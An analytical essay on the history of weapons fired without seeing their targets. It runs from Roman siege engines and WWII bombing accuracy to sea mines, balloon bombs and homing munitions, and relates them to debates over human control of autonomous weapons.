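Crews of stone-throwers had a harder time knowing what they would hit. A large machine threw a 26-kilogram stone perhaps 200 metres before it first bounced, and the stone might then travel as far as 370 metres from the machine. It could therefore hit anywhere along a strip of ground up to 170 metres long, and a defended wall often hid most of that strip from the crew.

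### The stones at Jotapata

Josephus describes such a bombardment in *The Wars of the Jews*. He commanded the defence of Jotapata, a hill town in Galilee, against the Roman general Vespasian in 67 CE. Vespasian set 160 engines around the town. They drove the defenders off the wall and made the streets within range too dangerous to enter. At night the defenders were lit up by their own fires but could not see the engines, which were too far off in the dark.

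One stone took off the head of a man standing near Josephus and flung the skull three stades, or about 550 metres. During the day, another hit a pregnant woman who had just come out of her house and threw the child about 90 metres. The distances are hard to believe. Josephus elsewhere gives the range of a heavy stone as two stades "and further", so the skull would have flown well beyond the stone's normal range. But he had no obvious reason to invent the woman's death, and stones aimed at a wall must often have landed among the houses behind it, so the crew probably killed her without ever seeing her.

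The Romans might not have spared her even if they had known she was there. When the town ran short of water, they could see over the wall to where people gathered for their ration, and they aimed there and killed many of them. Earlier in the campaign Vespasian had taken another town, found few men of fighting age in it, and had the young killed anyway. His soldiers were close enough to see whom they were killing. Josephus describes at length the force and noise of the engines at Jotapata, but he does not complain that the Romans shot without looking.

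At the siege of Jerusalem three years later, the people under attack could see more than the crews could. The stones were white, so watchmen on the towers could see one leave the engine and call out a warning. Those in its path threw themselves flat, and Josephus says the stones then did no harm. The Romans blackened the stones to make them harder to see, and they began killing people again.

### How well a trebuchet could be aimed

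The trebuchet, which threw stones from a sling at the end of a long pivoting beam, replaced the catapult in the Middle Ages. *The Trebuchet* (Chevedden, Eigenbrod and colleagues, 1995) reports that a medium-sized replica built by a Danish museum could place its shots in a six-metre square at 180 metres. That grouping presumably comes from later shots, because the museum's first trials, with half the planned counterweight, reached only 168 metres.

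In the first trials, the shots stayed within two or three metres of the intended line, but their distance varied more. A ball seated slightly differently in the sling could fall a metre or two long or short, gusts of wind mattered, and the first shot after a long pause fell well short because the ropes had tightened. The crew mostly used cement balls cast to the same weight. Medieval masons cut their stones by hand, so a medieval crew was probably less accurate. Cabinet's *Heavy artillery before gunpowder*, an Oxford teaching page, stresses how difficult these cumbersome machines were to aim. Some failed altogether. A replica built for Napoleon III threw its first shot 70 metres backwards, and in 1521 the first stone from a trebuchet that Cortés had ordered at Mexico City went straight up and wrecked the machine when it came down.

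Even a crew that could hit the right stretch of wall knew less about the people near it. Archaeology Magazine's *Medieval Scottish Man May Be First Confirmed Case of Death by Trebuchet* (2026) describes a skeleton from Stirling Castle with more than 160 fractures. The archaeologist Jo Buckberry concluded that something large and very fast had hit the man from behind, probably a trebuchet stone thrown during Edward I's siege in 1304. We cannot tell from the bones whether the crew could see him. Edward knew that there were people in the castle. According to a letter written at the siege, the garrison had offered to surrender, but he refused to let his men enter until his largest engine, the War Wolf, had struck the castle.

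Sometimes besiegers knew where a projectile would land but could not foresee its effects. In 1345–46 a Mongol army besieging Kaffa, in the Crimea, threw the bodies of plague victims into the town. Chevedden and colleagues write that merchants then carried the disease from Kaffa to Mediterranean ports.

### Massed arrows

When hundreds of archers shoot together, none of them needs to aim at a particular man. Josephus, who commanded the defenders at Jotapata, wrote that the Roman arrows blocked out the light. He had told his men to kneel under their shields until the archers had emptied their quivers. Around 134 CE Arrian, the Roman governor of Cappadocia, planned a similar barrage against a cavalry army. His troops were to keep silent until the riders came within range, then release arrows, javelins, bolts and stones together, so densely that the horses would panic.

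In Arrian's plan, it hardly mattered that the archers didn't know where each arrow would land. He had chosen the charging formation as the target and could see it, and it contained almost nobody except enemy soldiers and their horses. An arrow that missed one rider might hit the next. If archers shoot the same volley over a town wall, it lands in a street where they don't know who is walking. The more civilians there are among the soldiers, the more the archers need to know about where each arrow will land.

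Contemporaries objected to missile weapons, but usually for reasons other than uncertainty about what they would hit. Markowitz relates that King Archidamus III of Sparta saw a catapult demonstrated and lamented that a man's courage was no longer of any use. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of archers and crossbowmen against Christians, but its decree does not mention stray arrows.

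### Guns behind a hill

For most of their history cannon crews also fired at what they could see. The change came around 1900. RealClearHistory's *Enemy Location* (2018) traces it to the war of 1904–05 between Russia and Japan, when observers noticed that more powerful guns with smokeless propellant could fire accurately from hidden positions. A crew that cannot see its target points the gun by measurement:

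1. Somebody works out the direction and distance from the gun to the target, usually on a map.
2. The gunner looks through a dial sight, a sight mounted on a graduated circle, at a landmark visible from the gun, such as a church tower. He turns the gun until the angle between the barrel and the tower is the right one.
3. A printed table gives the barrel elevation and the amount of propellant for that distance.
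4. An observer who can see the target reports where the shell fell, and the crew corrects its aim.

European armies had primitive dial sights in the 1890s. According to Friends of the Canadian War Museum's *Indirect Fire* (2020), observers first sent corrections by flag and were using the telephone by 1905. Suppose the first two shells fall 400 metres apart, one beyond the target and one short of it. A third shell aimed halfway between them narrows the gap to 200 metres, a fourth to 100 and a fifth to 50. The observer only needs to judge whether each shell fell long or short, but every trial shell hits whatever is where it lands.

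The attackers did not necessarily know less as a result. At the siege of Port Arthur in 1904, according to *The Great Siege*, 130 miles of telephone wire ran to the hilltop post of the commander of the Japanese siege artillery. He normally told his batteries which positions to fire at and how many shells they could use that day, and he could take over the whole bombardment during an attack. A gunner at Port Arthur saw less than Caesar's gunner had, but an observer on a hill could see ground that no catapult crew could, and he could ask for the fire to stop. If the wire broke or the observer died, the guns could keep firing on their last settings without anyone knowing what they were hitting.

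Trial shells also warned the enemy. At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire without them. Surveyors had fixed the positions of the guns on accurate maps, and specialists had located German batteries from their flashes and sound. The gunners had to correct in advance for errors an observer would normally have noticed. As a barrel wears, its shells leave more slowly. In a vacuum the range varies with the square of the speed, so a shell that leaves one per cent too slowly falls two per cent short, which is 200 metres at a range of ten kilometres. Air resistance makes the loss somewhat smaller. Wind also pushes shells off line. If a shell leaves at 500 metres per second and takes 30 seconds to travel ten kilometres, air resistance has delayed it by about ten seconds, and a steady crosswind of ten metres per second moves it roughly 100 metres sideways. The British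 measured the speed of each gun's shells beforehand and sent the batteries regular weather reports.

These methods let gunners hit a place with some confidence even when nobody was watching it. The target was a German battery or trench located earlier, and the staff's information about it dated from the last photograph or sound recording. They had good reason to expect soldiers there but could not know who else was nearby.

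The Paris Gun, with which the German army shelled the French capital from about 120 kilometres away between March and August 1918, needed the same corrections in an extreme form. Each shot wore the barrel so badly that the crew fired numbered shells in order, each slightly wider than the one before. They also allowed for the rotation of the earth. With these corrections they could hit Paris, but not a chosen target within it. On Good Friday a shell struck the church of Saint-Gervais during a service and killed more than 80 people. The gunners had not aimed at the church and could not have known that it was full, but people in Allied countries considered the deaths an atrocity. The crew knew they were firing at a large city full of civilians. As with the shells that scatter over a village, they had in effect chosen the whole city as their target.

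### The bombers that missed by more than five miles

Royal Air Force crews who bombed Germany at night in 1941 had specific orders, such as to attack a railway yard. They navigated in darkness, often over cloud and under fire, and reported afterwards what they had hit. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted these reports. In the first half of August, D. M. Butt, a member of the War Cabinet secretariat, examined 633 photographs that bombers had taken on night operations in June and July. He identified the ground in each photograph and compared it with where the aircraft was supposed to have been. His results count only aircraft recorded as having attacked their target.

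| Targets or conditions | Share of aircraft that came within five miles (8 km) |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft sent out never claimed to have attacked, and only about two in nine of all those sent out got within five miles of the target.

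A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, or 203 square kilometres. If the bombs that reached it fell evenly over the circle, about one in 200 would have landed on any given square kilometre. Over the Ruhr, where only one attacking aircraft in ten reached the circle, the share would have been about one bomb in 2,000. A crew sent to hit a railway yard of that size would nearly always have hit something else.

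Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, objected that such poor bombing could not have caused the damage known to have occurred. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, said that the weather had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and that squadrons tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later took over the command, believed that the cameras went to the best crews, so it is unclear which way the sample was biased. Butt acknowledged that nearly half the pictures had not been taken at the moment of bombing. For those, he compared the place in the photograph with the navigator's calculated position.

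These are reasons to doubt the exact fractions, but they fall far short of showing that crews usually knew what they were hitting. Postwar studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. On the night of 1 October 1941, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, observers reported British aircraft over 27 other towns. Some of these towns were on the way to the targets, but Chemnitz, near the Czech border, was not.

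Most of the crews seem to have sincerely believed they had attacked the target they had chosen or accepted. In terms of the tracking test, they would have believed much the same wherever their aircraft had been. They were in a worse position than a Roman crew at Jotapata, which might not see who was behind the wall but knew which town it was attacking.

Churchill called Butt's report "a very serious paper", and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, made better navigation a priority. But new equipment would take time, and in September the Air Staff drew up a plan for attacks on whole towns. The planners based it on the German raid on Coventry, which had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. They envisaged destroying 43 German towns with some 15 million people, and wanted 4,000 heavy bombers to do it. They counted on damage to civilian morale as well as to factories.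 Churchill doubted that the plan would win the war but supported building up the bomber force.

A bomber that could not find a railway yard had a better chance of finding a city. After August 1941, the people in charge could predict more accurately what their bombs would hit because they had chosen targets as large as their errors. The air force gained foresight, one of the five parts of control, but people in the cities were in greater danger than before.

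### Daylight and the V-2

American bombers over Germany flew mainly by day, when crews could in principle see their targets. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry, reported in 1945 that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet (305 metres) of the aim point. If the misses followed a bell curve, the circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs fall, was about 540 metres. The share within 1,000 feet later rose, reaching 70 per cent in February 1945, which implies a radius of about 230 metres on the same assumption.

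Cloud covered many targets, and crews then bombed by radar. Even in clear weather, many bombardiers did not aim. They released their bombs when the lead aircraft did, to keep the formation's bombs together. Bombardiers in the following aircraft could look down at the town, but someone else decided when they should release. Unlike the British, who now targeted cities, American commanders had chosen factories. But when a factory stood in a residential district, many of the bombs were likely to fall among the people living nearby.

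The German crews who launched V-2 rockets at London from September 1944 knew still less. The rocket flew for about five minutes, and they could influence its course only during the first minute or so, while the engine was burning. Nobody on the launching side could see it land. The rockets scattered over many kilometres, while a person walks only about 420 metres in five minutes, so the rocket's error mattered far more than anything people on the ground did during the flight. Even with a live picture of the aim point, the crew would have known almost nothing about whom they would kill.

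In November 1944 one V-2 rocket killed more than 160 people in and around a Woolworths store in south-east London, and V-2s killed over 2,700 people in Britain in total. The Germans relied on agents in England to tell them where the rockets were landing, but those agents worked for the British and sent false reports meant to draw the aim away from central London. So the Germans, like Butt's bomber crews, were mistaken about where their weapons were hitting. But they knew they were attacking a city, and they did so because people lived there. The "V" stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation.

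### Shelling places where the enemy might be

In Vietnam, American gun crews could know precisely where their shells would land, but they regularly fired without anyone in the chain of command knowing who, if anyone, was there. Soldiers called this harassing and interdiction fire. Staff officers picked road junctions, stretches of trail and suspected camps, often from old reports, and the crews fired a few shells at each during the night at irregular times to make movement dangerous and deprive the enemy of sleep. Nobody observed the results.

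To avoid hitting civilians, the army usually sought clearance from South Vietnamese officials, and it relied on curfews and on declarations that an area was free of civilians. But farmers stayed in such areas or came back to them, and gunners with clearance from the provincial capital still did not know who was on the path at three in the morning. Many American officers doubted that the shelling achieved much, and the army cut it back later in the war.

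Igloo White was an American attempt to learn what their bombs would hit. From 1967, aircraft dropped sensors into the jungle along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths North Vietnam used to send men and supplies south through Laos. The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* describes how the system worked. Some sensors detected sound, others vibration or traces of human urine. Their signals carried only about 20 miles, so aircraft circled overhead to relay them to a base in Thailand, where two IBM computers helped turn them into coordinates for the bombers.

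The sensors responded to signs of trucks and soldiers. The North Vietnamese learned to draw the bombers with recordings of engines and hanging buckets of urine. The system could not tell soldiers from civilians. Because of the delay between a signal and the bombing, the Americans sometimes bombed a whole area in which a single sensor might have gone off. The account in The Nation, an opinion piece against autonomous weapons, supports the claim that people ordered and carried out attacks in response to a signal without anyone having looked at what caused it. The article goes further and concludes that the computers, not people, made the decision to kill, but by its own description people placed the sensors, wrote the programs, flew the aircraft and released the bombs.

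The jungle canopy hid the trail from the air, so bombing on an Igloo White sensor signal was better founded than harassing fire, because even a signal five minutes old is some evidence that something is there. But the signal provided no information about most of the surrounding area, so it was a poor justification for bombing all of it.

### Unavoidable ignorance and accepted ignorance

Horowitz and Scharre are largely right on the narrow point, since hardly any of these people had full awareness of the place they were attacking. Caesar's gunner at Avaricum did, and an artillery observer with a clear view and a working telephone could come close, but most were partly ignorant. This does not by itself show that they lacked control, because they were ignorant for different reasons.

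Some of this ignorance was unavoidable. The crew at Jotapata could not see through a wall, and a bomber crew in June 1941 had no instrument that would have revealed a navigation error of twenty miles. In other cases the attackers could have found out and did not try, or found out and carried on. Even within the same attack, headquarters could sometimes find out what the crews could not. Butt needed only about two weeks and a stack of photographs that the air force already had. Peirse had some warning even earlier, having estimated in October 1940 that only one in three of his aircraft attacked the primary target on shorter flights and one in five on longer ones. By September 1941 the planners knew roughly how large the errors were and had designed attacks that made use of them. Harassing fire went further, because it did not require anyone to know who was at the target.

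How an army tracks its own soldiers is useful evidence of how much it could know about what its weapons will hit. Gunners supporting an infantry attack need to know where the infantry is, and armies have spent heavily on maps, telephones, signal flares and timetables for that purpose. If a headquarters tracks its own patrols through a valley to the nearest hundred metres but keeps no record of the villages there, it has the means to know more and does not use them on the villagers' behalf.

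Whether ignorance reduced a commander's control over a particular attack depends on what he would have done with better information. If he would have held fire on learning that a family had moved in behind the wall, he lacked control in that respect, because his ignorance kept him from making that choice. If he would have attacked anyway, the ignorance changed nothing, and he had about as much control as he wanted. For ancient sieges, the evidence is seldom more than a general's conduct elsewhere, and Vespasian's suggests that he would have attacked anyway. Records from the twentieth century are better. They include target files, orders to cancel or continue attacks when reports of civilians came in, and changes in practice after inquiries such as Butt's.

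Historical records can't settle whether a commander who chooses to fire without knowing what he will hit has control, because the answer depends on how control is defined. Wood's view of the man who fires blindly into the air implies that this commander has control and is using it recklessly. Under ICRAC's conditions he has no control, even if he chose freely to fire. He would be to blame on either view, but a night of harassing fire in Vietnam would count as an example of human control only on Wood's.

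## Mines, drifting bombs and homing weapons: who chose the target?

Soldiers who buried a mine at a Vietnamese road junction chose the place, but not when the mine would explode or whom it would hit. It exploded only when somebody came along, by which time the soldiers might be far away. A shell fired at the same junction exploded when it landed, whether or not anyone was there.

Selecting means settling which of several possible people or objects a weapon strikes, and triggering means setting the weapon off. A swordsman does both in one movement, but a machine can do the triggering without the selecting. In the Second World War, engineers fitted anti-aircraft shells with a tiny radio that burst the shell when the echo from an aircraft grew strong enough. An article in The Conversation uses this proximity fuse as an early case of technology that sometimes took people out of the loop completely.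 But the gunners had already picked out the aircraft and aimed at it, and the fuse only timed the burst.

### Ships and balloons on the wind

Fire ships were among the first large weapons that nobody could stop after release. A crew sailed an old ship full of tar and other fuel towards an anchored fleet, fixed the rudder, lit a fuse and rowed away. The English sent eight against the Spanish Armada off Calais in August 1588. No Spanish ship caught fire, but the captains cut their anchor cables and the fleet scattered. Three years earlier, the defenders of Antwerp had chosen to attack a bridge that the besieging Spanish army had built across the Scheldt. They floated two ships packed with gunpowder down the river towards it, and a clockwork mechanism detonated one at the bridge, killing several hundred soldiers.

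The Austrian army tried something similar with balloons when it besieged Venice in 1849. Airminded's *The first air bomb* (2009) reprints a newspaper summary of a letter from the inventor, the artillery officer Franz von Uchatius. On 15 July two balloons carrying shrapnel bombs rose from the deck of a steamer. They drifted 3,500 fathoms (about 6.4 kilometres) towards the city before the bombs exploded after 23 minutes, as planned. HistoryNet puts the number of balloons at some 200 and says the wind changed soon after the launch, so most missed. The letter is better evidence for the number, if the newspaper summarised it correctly.

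The crew had to set the timer according to the wind. To cover that distance in 23 minutes, a balloon needs a wind of about 4.6 metres per second. If the wind was ten per cent stronger than the crew thought, the bomb would explode 640 metres past the target. If it turned by 20 degrees just after the launch, the bomb would explode more than two kilometres to one side. The crew could therefore choose Venice as a target, but nothing smaller. Press reports from early 1849 described an earlier plan that would have left more to human judgement. The bombs were to be fired electrically, through a long copper wire from a battery on the shore, so somebody could have watched the balloon and picked the moment.

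Japan's balloon bombs of 1944–45 relied on air pressure instead of a timer. According to American Heritage's *The Fu-go Project*, the sun warmed the hydrogen by day and the balloon rose to as much as 38,000 feet (11,600 metres), then sank as the gas cooled at night. Smithsonian Magazine's *One Balloon Bomber, Slightly Used* says that pressure switches then set off small charges that dropped some of the 32 sandbags to keep the balloon in the fast winds above about 30,000 feet. When the ballast ran out, the mechanism released the bombs.

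This device measured height but not position. The sandbags served as a crude clock, and the designers relied on the wind to carry the balloon to North America by the time the last one fell. The crossing of about 10,000 kilometres took some 60 hours. If the wind averaged ten per cent less than they expected, the bombs would fall 1,000 kilometres short.

Japan launched about 9,000 balloons, and perhaps a thousand arrived, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs*. On 10 March 1945, one hit a power line and cut the electricity to the Hanford works in Washington State, where reactors were making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The plant needed about three days to return to full power. Nobody in Japan had chosen Hanford as a target or found out about the power cut. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Balloon Bombs "Fu-Go"* (2016) reports that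 the Japanese heard of only one balloon incident in America, from a Chinese newspaper.

The only deaths came on 5 May 1945, about a month after the launches had stopped. A Sunday school party found a fallen balloon in the woods near Bly, Oregon. A bomb that was meant to explode on landing instead worked like a land mine, exploding after they found it and killing Elsie Mitchell, who was five months pregnant, and five children aged 11 to 14.

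Neither the wind nor the pressure switches selected anybody, since a balloon would have come down in the same wood if nobody had been there. These weapons missed by hundreds of kilometres where a gun crew might miss by fifty metres, but the error was still one of accuracy, not target selection.

### The generals' quarrel of 1862

During the American Civil War, Confederate troops buried land mines that exploded under enough pressure from a soldier's foot. Gabriel Rains, the brigadier general who designed them, had first experimented with explosive traps while fighting the Seminole in Florida. In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn describes the "Rains Patent" as a sheet-iron mine with a brass cap, sealed in beeswax to protect the fuse.

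When the Confederates abandoned Yorktown, Virginia, in May 1862, Rains left mines in the earthworks that caused about thirty casualties. During the retreat, his men also buried a few artillery shells in the road near Williamsburg, and Union cavalry rode over them, according to NCpedia. A Union officer whose account appears in History of War's *Official Records of the Rebellion* saw a young telegraph operator die in the streets of Yorktown. On his way to reconnect a wire, the operator had stepped on a shell hidden at the foot of a telegraph pole. George McClellan, the Union commander, called the Confederates' conduct "murderous and barbarous". He then made prisoners remove the mines at their own risk, according to Invention & Technology's *The Infernal Machine*.

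On 11 May Rains's superior, General James Longstreet, also objected to the mines and told him to lay no more, because he did not consider them "a proper or effective method of war". In his reply, which is in the official war records (*Series I Volume XI-III Serial 14*), Rains argued that mines were as proper as ambushes and hidden guns. He had heard that the enemy meant to tunnel under a Confederate redoubt and blow it up, and he asked why smaller mines should be worse. He also saw a practical use for mines as an alarm. His volunteers fired so often without cause that nobody heeded a sentry's warning shot, but everyone would notice an exploding shell.

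Rains wrote that he needed only a shell that his men could arm and disarm in a moment and a sentinel to keep their own side away. This would have given him a fair amount of control, since the sentinel could have seen who was coming and someone could have disarmed the shell. On the Williamsburg road, his men buried the shells and marched on without leaving a sentinel.

General D. H. Hill backed Rains and wrote that "all means of destroying our brutal enemies are lawful and proper". The ruling of the Confederate secretary of war, George Randolph, is on the next page of *Series I Volume XI-III Serial 14*. Randolph thought that whether soldiers could plant shells depended on the purpose. They could plant them in a road to check a pursuit or in a parapet to stop an assault, but not merely to kill a few of the enemy. By the same principle, they could use a rifle to shoot a general but not a sentry.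 If Rains would not give way to Longstreet, he could move to the river defences, where mines were "clearly admissible", and he did so in June.

Neither Randolph nor Longstreet objected that the victim set off the shell, or that Rains could not know who the victim would be. McClellan complained mostly that shells were hidden in everyday places, such as wells and barrels of flour, though Rains denied having laid such booby traps. Rains compared his shells with tunnelling, but when Union engineers blew up Confederate positions from below at Vicksburg in 1863 and Petersburg in 1864, somebody lit the fuse and knew whose trench was overhead. Nobody draws that distinction in the surviving letters of 1862, so the quarrel is poor evidence that soldiers of the time thought the loss of control was the main wrong. The objections did not last, and by the end of the war, according to NCpedia, some 1,300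 of Rains's shells lay in the defences of Richmond and his underwater mines had sunk about 58 Union vessels.

### Drifting mines and the one-hour rule

Governments objected to the loss of control much more explicitly after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Both navies laid contact mines, which floated below the surface on a chain. In a common design, soft lead horns stuck out of the casing. When a hull bent a horn, a glass tube inside the horn broke, and its acid activated a small battery that fired the charge.

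A U.S. Navy memorandum, enclosed with the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906), put the number of mines in and around the approaches to Port Arthur at 3,000 to 5,000. Many broke loose when their chains rusted or wore through. If a chain broke near the seabed, the chain's weight held the drifting mine under the surface, where no lookout could see it. In September 1905, the month the war ended, an American squadron passed the Shantung Promontory safely. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing sixteen people.

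The memorandum lists 19 ships lost to drifting mines, four of them British. The British government knew of only two British losses, according to Hansard (1907), so the count was uncertain. *The Peace Conference* (1907), a report in The Press from The Hague, recorded China's statement that hundreds of its fishermen and sailors had died. A Chinese admiral sent ships to hunt for mines, and notices advertised a reward of 2,000 taels of silver for each one captured.

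In *Some Questions of International Law Arising from the Russo-Japanese War, Pt. V*, the American professor Hershey (1904) considered the charges against Russia unproven. But he saw a strong presumption that its navy had been careless in laying the mines or negligent "in controlling them after they were laid". So he assumed that a navy still had to control a mine after laying it.

In October 1906 Elihu Root, the American secretary of state, wrote that mines were as legitimate as torpedoes, but only "under conditions of reasonable control", which meant control over where the mines were dangerous and for how long. This is close to what Wood now requires of weapons that select their own targets. Root rejected the idea that navies could lay mines freely and pay for the damage, because nobody could establish whose mine had sunk a particular ship. Drifting mines therefore removed accountability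 as well as most other parts of control.

The U.S. Navy wanted to ban unanchored contact mines altogether because governments would never agree on what a "limited time" meant. But it defended mines in general with an argument much like the one Scharre made a century later. The acting secretary of the navy wrote that people usually attack new weapons on humanitarian grounds but eventually accept them, provided the weapons are not treacherous and do not cause suffering out of proportion to their purpose.

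Governments negotiated a treaty at The Hague in 1907. Russia and Japan, which had laid the mines, both wanted to prohibit unanchored ones entirely, according to The Spectator (1907). Germany, with support from Austria and Russia, resisted a Dutch proposal to let navies lay mines in the zone of operations if they became harmless within two hours, as Taranaki Daily News' *Floating Mines* (1907) reported. Hague Convention VIII, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in full, contains these rules:

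- Unanchored contact mines must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".
- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.
- Those who lay anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow, and remove the mines after the war.

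A mine drifting at one knot travels less than two kilometres in an hour but more than 1,300 in a month, so the one-hour limit also restricts the area at risk. The convention doesn't define "control", but since a ship's hull sets off the explosion, the word presumably means staying close enough to watch the mine, warn other ships or recover it. On this reading, people can control a weapon that its victim triggers, as long as they keep it within known limits.

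Anchored mines remained lawful even though the navy that laid them could not know which ship would hit one. Many officers thought of them as fixed defences. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) quotes a description of the mine as "a purely defensive weapon" from a letter written in about 1910. In the American harbour defences, pilots guided friendly and neutral ships through the minefields, so those ships were much less likely to hit a mine.

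The convention was weak in practice. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in a war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it influenced customary law. The convention also covers only contact mines, not later mines triggered by a ship's magnetism, sound or water pressure. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both world wars had amply shown that the rules were insufficient.

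### Torpedoes that steered by sound

The torpedoes of 1907 ran straight, so whoever aimed one chose the target. In 1943 Germany and the United States introduced torpedoes that steered towards noise. The German T5, which U-boats first used against convoys that September, had underwater microphones in its nose. If the sound was louder on the left, the rudder turned the torpedo left. It could run for seven to eight minutes at about 24 knots, covering nearly six kilometres.

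A U-boat commander normally fired the torpedo at a particular escort ship, but its microphones responded to loudness, which depends on distance as well as on the engine. Sound intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a freighter 1,000 metres away has to make four times as much noise as an escort 500 metres away to register equally strongly. If the escort slowed down or turned away, the torpedo might steer for a ship the commander had not selected.

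The T5 torpedo homed on the loudest noise nearby, which might be the U-boat that fired it. Crews therefore had orders to dive or go silent after firing, which kept them from seeing what they hit. In the first convoy battle with the T5, they believed they had sunk about a dozen escorts but had actually sunk three. The Allies soon had ships tow noisy metal devices behind them, and many torpedoes homed on those instead.

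The American equivalent, code-named Fido, used the same principle, but its users had generally selected the target. An aircraft dropped it beside the swirl where a submarine had just dived, and usually the only possible target in range was the one the crew had seen. A U-boat commander in the middle of a convoy had selected his target only provisionally.

The best-documented cases of submarines sinking themselves involved ordinary torpedoes meant to run straight, not homing ones. On the night of 24–25 October 1944, USS *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport. The torpedo turned left, circled back and struck the submarine's stern. The captain saw it coming from the bridge and ordered emergency speed, but he had only seconds to get clear, and 78 men died. USS *Tullibee* had probably sunk in the same way that March, with only one survivor.

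*Tang*'s captain had chosen the right target. Once the torpedo turned, he knew exactly what it would hit but could not stop it. The steering fault took away that part of his control and showed how much his foresight had depended on the machinery, but it did not mean that the torpedo chose the target.

### Weapons that search an area

In the 1980s the U.S. Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew to an area beyond the horizon, searched it with a radar seeker and attacked a ship it found there. Scharre reports that the navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s and that, as officers recalled, nobody had ever properly understood how to use it. Crews had no good way of learning where to send it. If they had known where the Soviet ships were, they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

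The missile needed about half an hour to fly its full range of about 460 kilometres. In that time a warship at 30 knots could move about 29 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,600 square kilometres. If the last sighting was an hour old at launch, the area grew to more than 22,000 square kilometres. Merchant ships would often be in the area too.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, flies to an area chosen in advance and circles there, searching for radars. Its seeker compares incoming radio signals with the types of radar its users have told it to attack, and when one matches, the Harpy dives on the transmitter. It cannot home in on a radar while the radar is switched off. Its users choose the area and the type of radar, but they may not know about the particular radar it attacks. Radar signals are a better clue to a military target than weight or engine noise,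 since few civilians operate air defence radars, but the seeker does not detect people standing near the radar.

The Russian PMK-2 is a mine with a homing torpedo inside. It stays under water until its sensors detect a submarine, then releases the torpedo, which chases the submarine. The mine's position limits the danger much as an anchor chain does, but the torpedo can reach well beyond that position. In 2014, Scharre counted only the Harpy and the PMK-2 as fully autonomous weapons.

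He found it odd that so few existed, since the technology for a radar-hunting weapon was decades old. The American experience with the Tomahawk suggests that a searching weapon is of little use to a force that doesn't know where to send it. Armed forces also have their own reasons for keeping a person in the loop, including the cost of a wasted munition. The United States developed a searching munition called LOCAAS in the 1990s and never deployed it. By 2014 its designers were working on a version with a person in the loop, and Israel had given the Harpy's successor, the Harop, an operator who approves the target.

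Scharre's count depends on how he defines semi-autonomous weapons, because he includes those that select individual targets from a group a person has chosen. The Swedish and French artillery shell Bonus, which Ukraine has fired since 2022, releases two submunitions that each scan an area up to about 200 metres across for vehicles as they fall. After the gunners choose a column of tanks to fire at, the sensors select which tanks in it to attack.

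### What armies have used since

Claims of autonomous attacks have multiplied since 2014, but few are easy to confirm. A UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that "hunted down" soldiers in Libya in 2020. Kallenborn writes that what happened remains unclear. Turkey denies having used the drone autonomously, but Kallenborn finds it plausible that the drone can work that way.

In Ukraine, many drones now carry software for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link, so the pilot has still selected the target. In 2025, however, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and choose targets by itself.

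American forces first used the LUCAS attack drone against Iran in February 2026, according to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*. Engineers copied its design from the Iranian Shahed-136, whose basic version flies to coordinates entered by a person. The article discusses LUCAS among autonomous weapons, but a drone can fly without a pilot and still not select its own target. A drone sent to a building's coordinates works like a cruise missile but costs less.

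### Do mines show that control was absent, or that people objected to its loss?

Kallenborn uses the Rains mine to argue that autonomous weapons have been part of war "for centuries". On his account, such a weapon needs only a sensor (here, the brass cap), a way of processing what it senses, and a harmful payload. He is right about the victims, since nobody on Rains's side picked out the telegraph operator, and nobody could have called off the explosion as the operator walked up to the pole. The case counts against the claim that people chose the target of every weapon before the computer age.

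On the other reading, the rules on mines are evidence that governments regarded this loss of control as wrong. Bell (2025), a colonel at the U.S. Army War College, calls land mines a "stark warning" against weapons that escape human control once deployed in *Navigating the Minefield*. The strongest support for this reading is the wording of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which 164 states had joined by Bell's count, though not the United States, Russia or China. The treaty defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It therefore bans a charge that the victim sets off but allows a soldier to fire the same charge by wire while watching the enemy approach.

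There is evidence against this reading too. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, although a lorry full of refugees can set one off. Campaigners also won support mainly by showing how many civilians had lost limbs or died long after wars had ended. Governments may have objected to the loss of control only because it caused this harm. If so, a mine that switched itself off after two days should have been acceptable. The United States sought an exception for some self-destructing mines during the negotiations in 1997, and the other governments refused it. That suggests duration was not their only concern, though some also doubted that the mines would switch off reliably.

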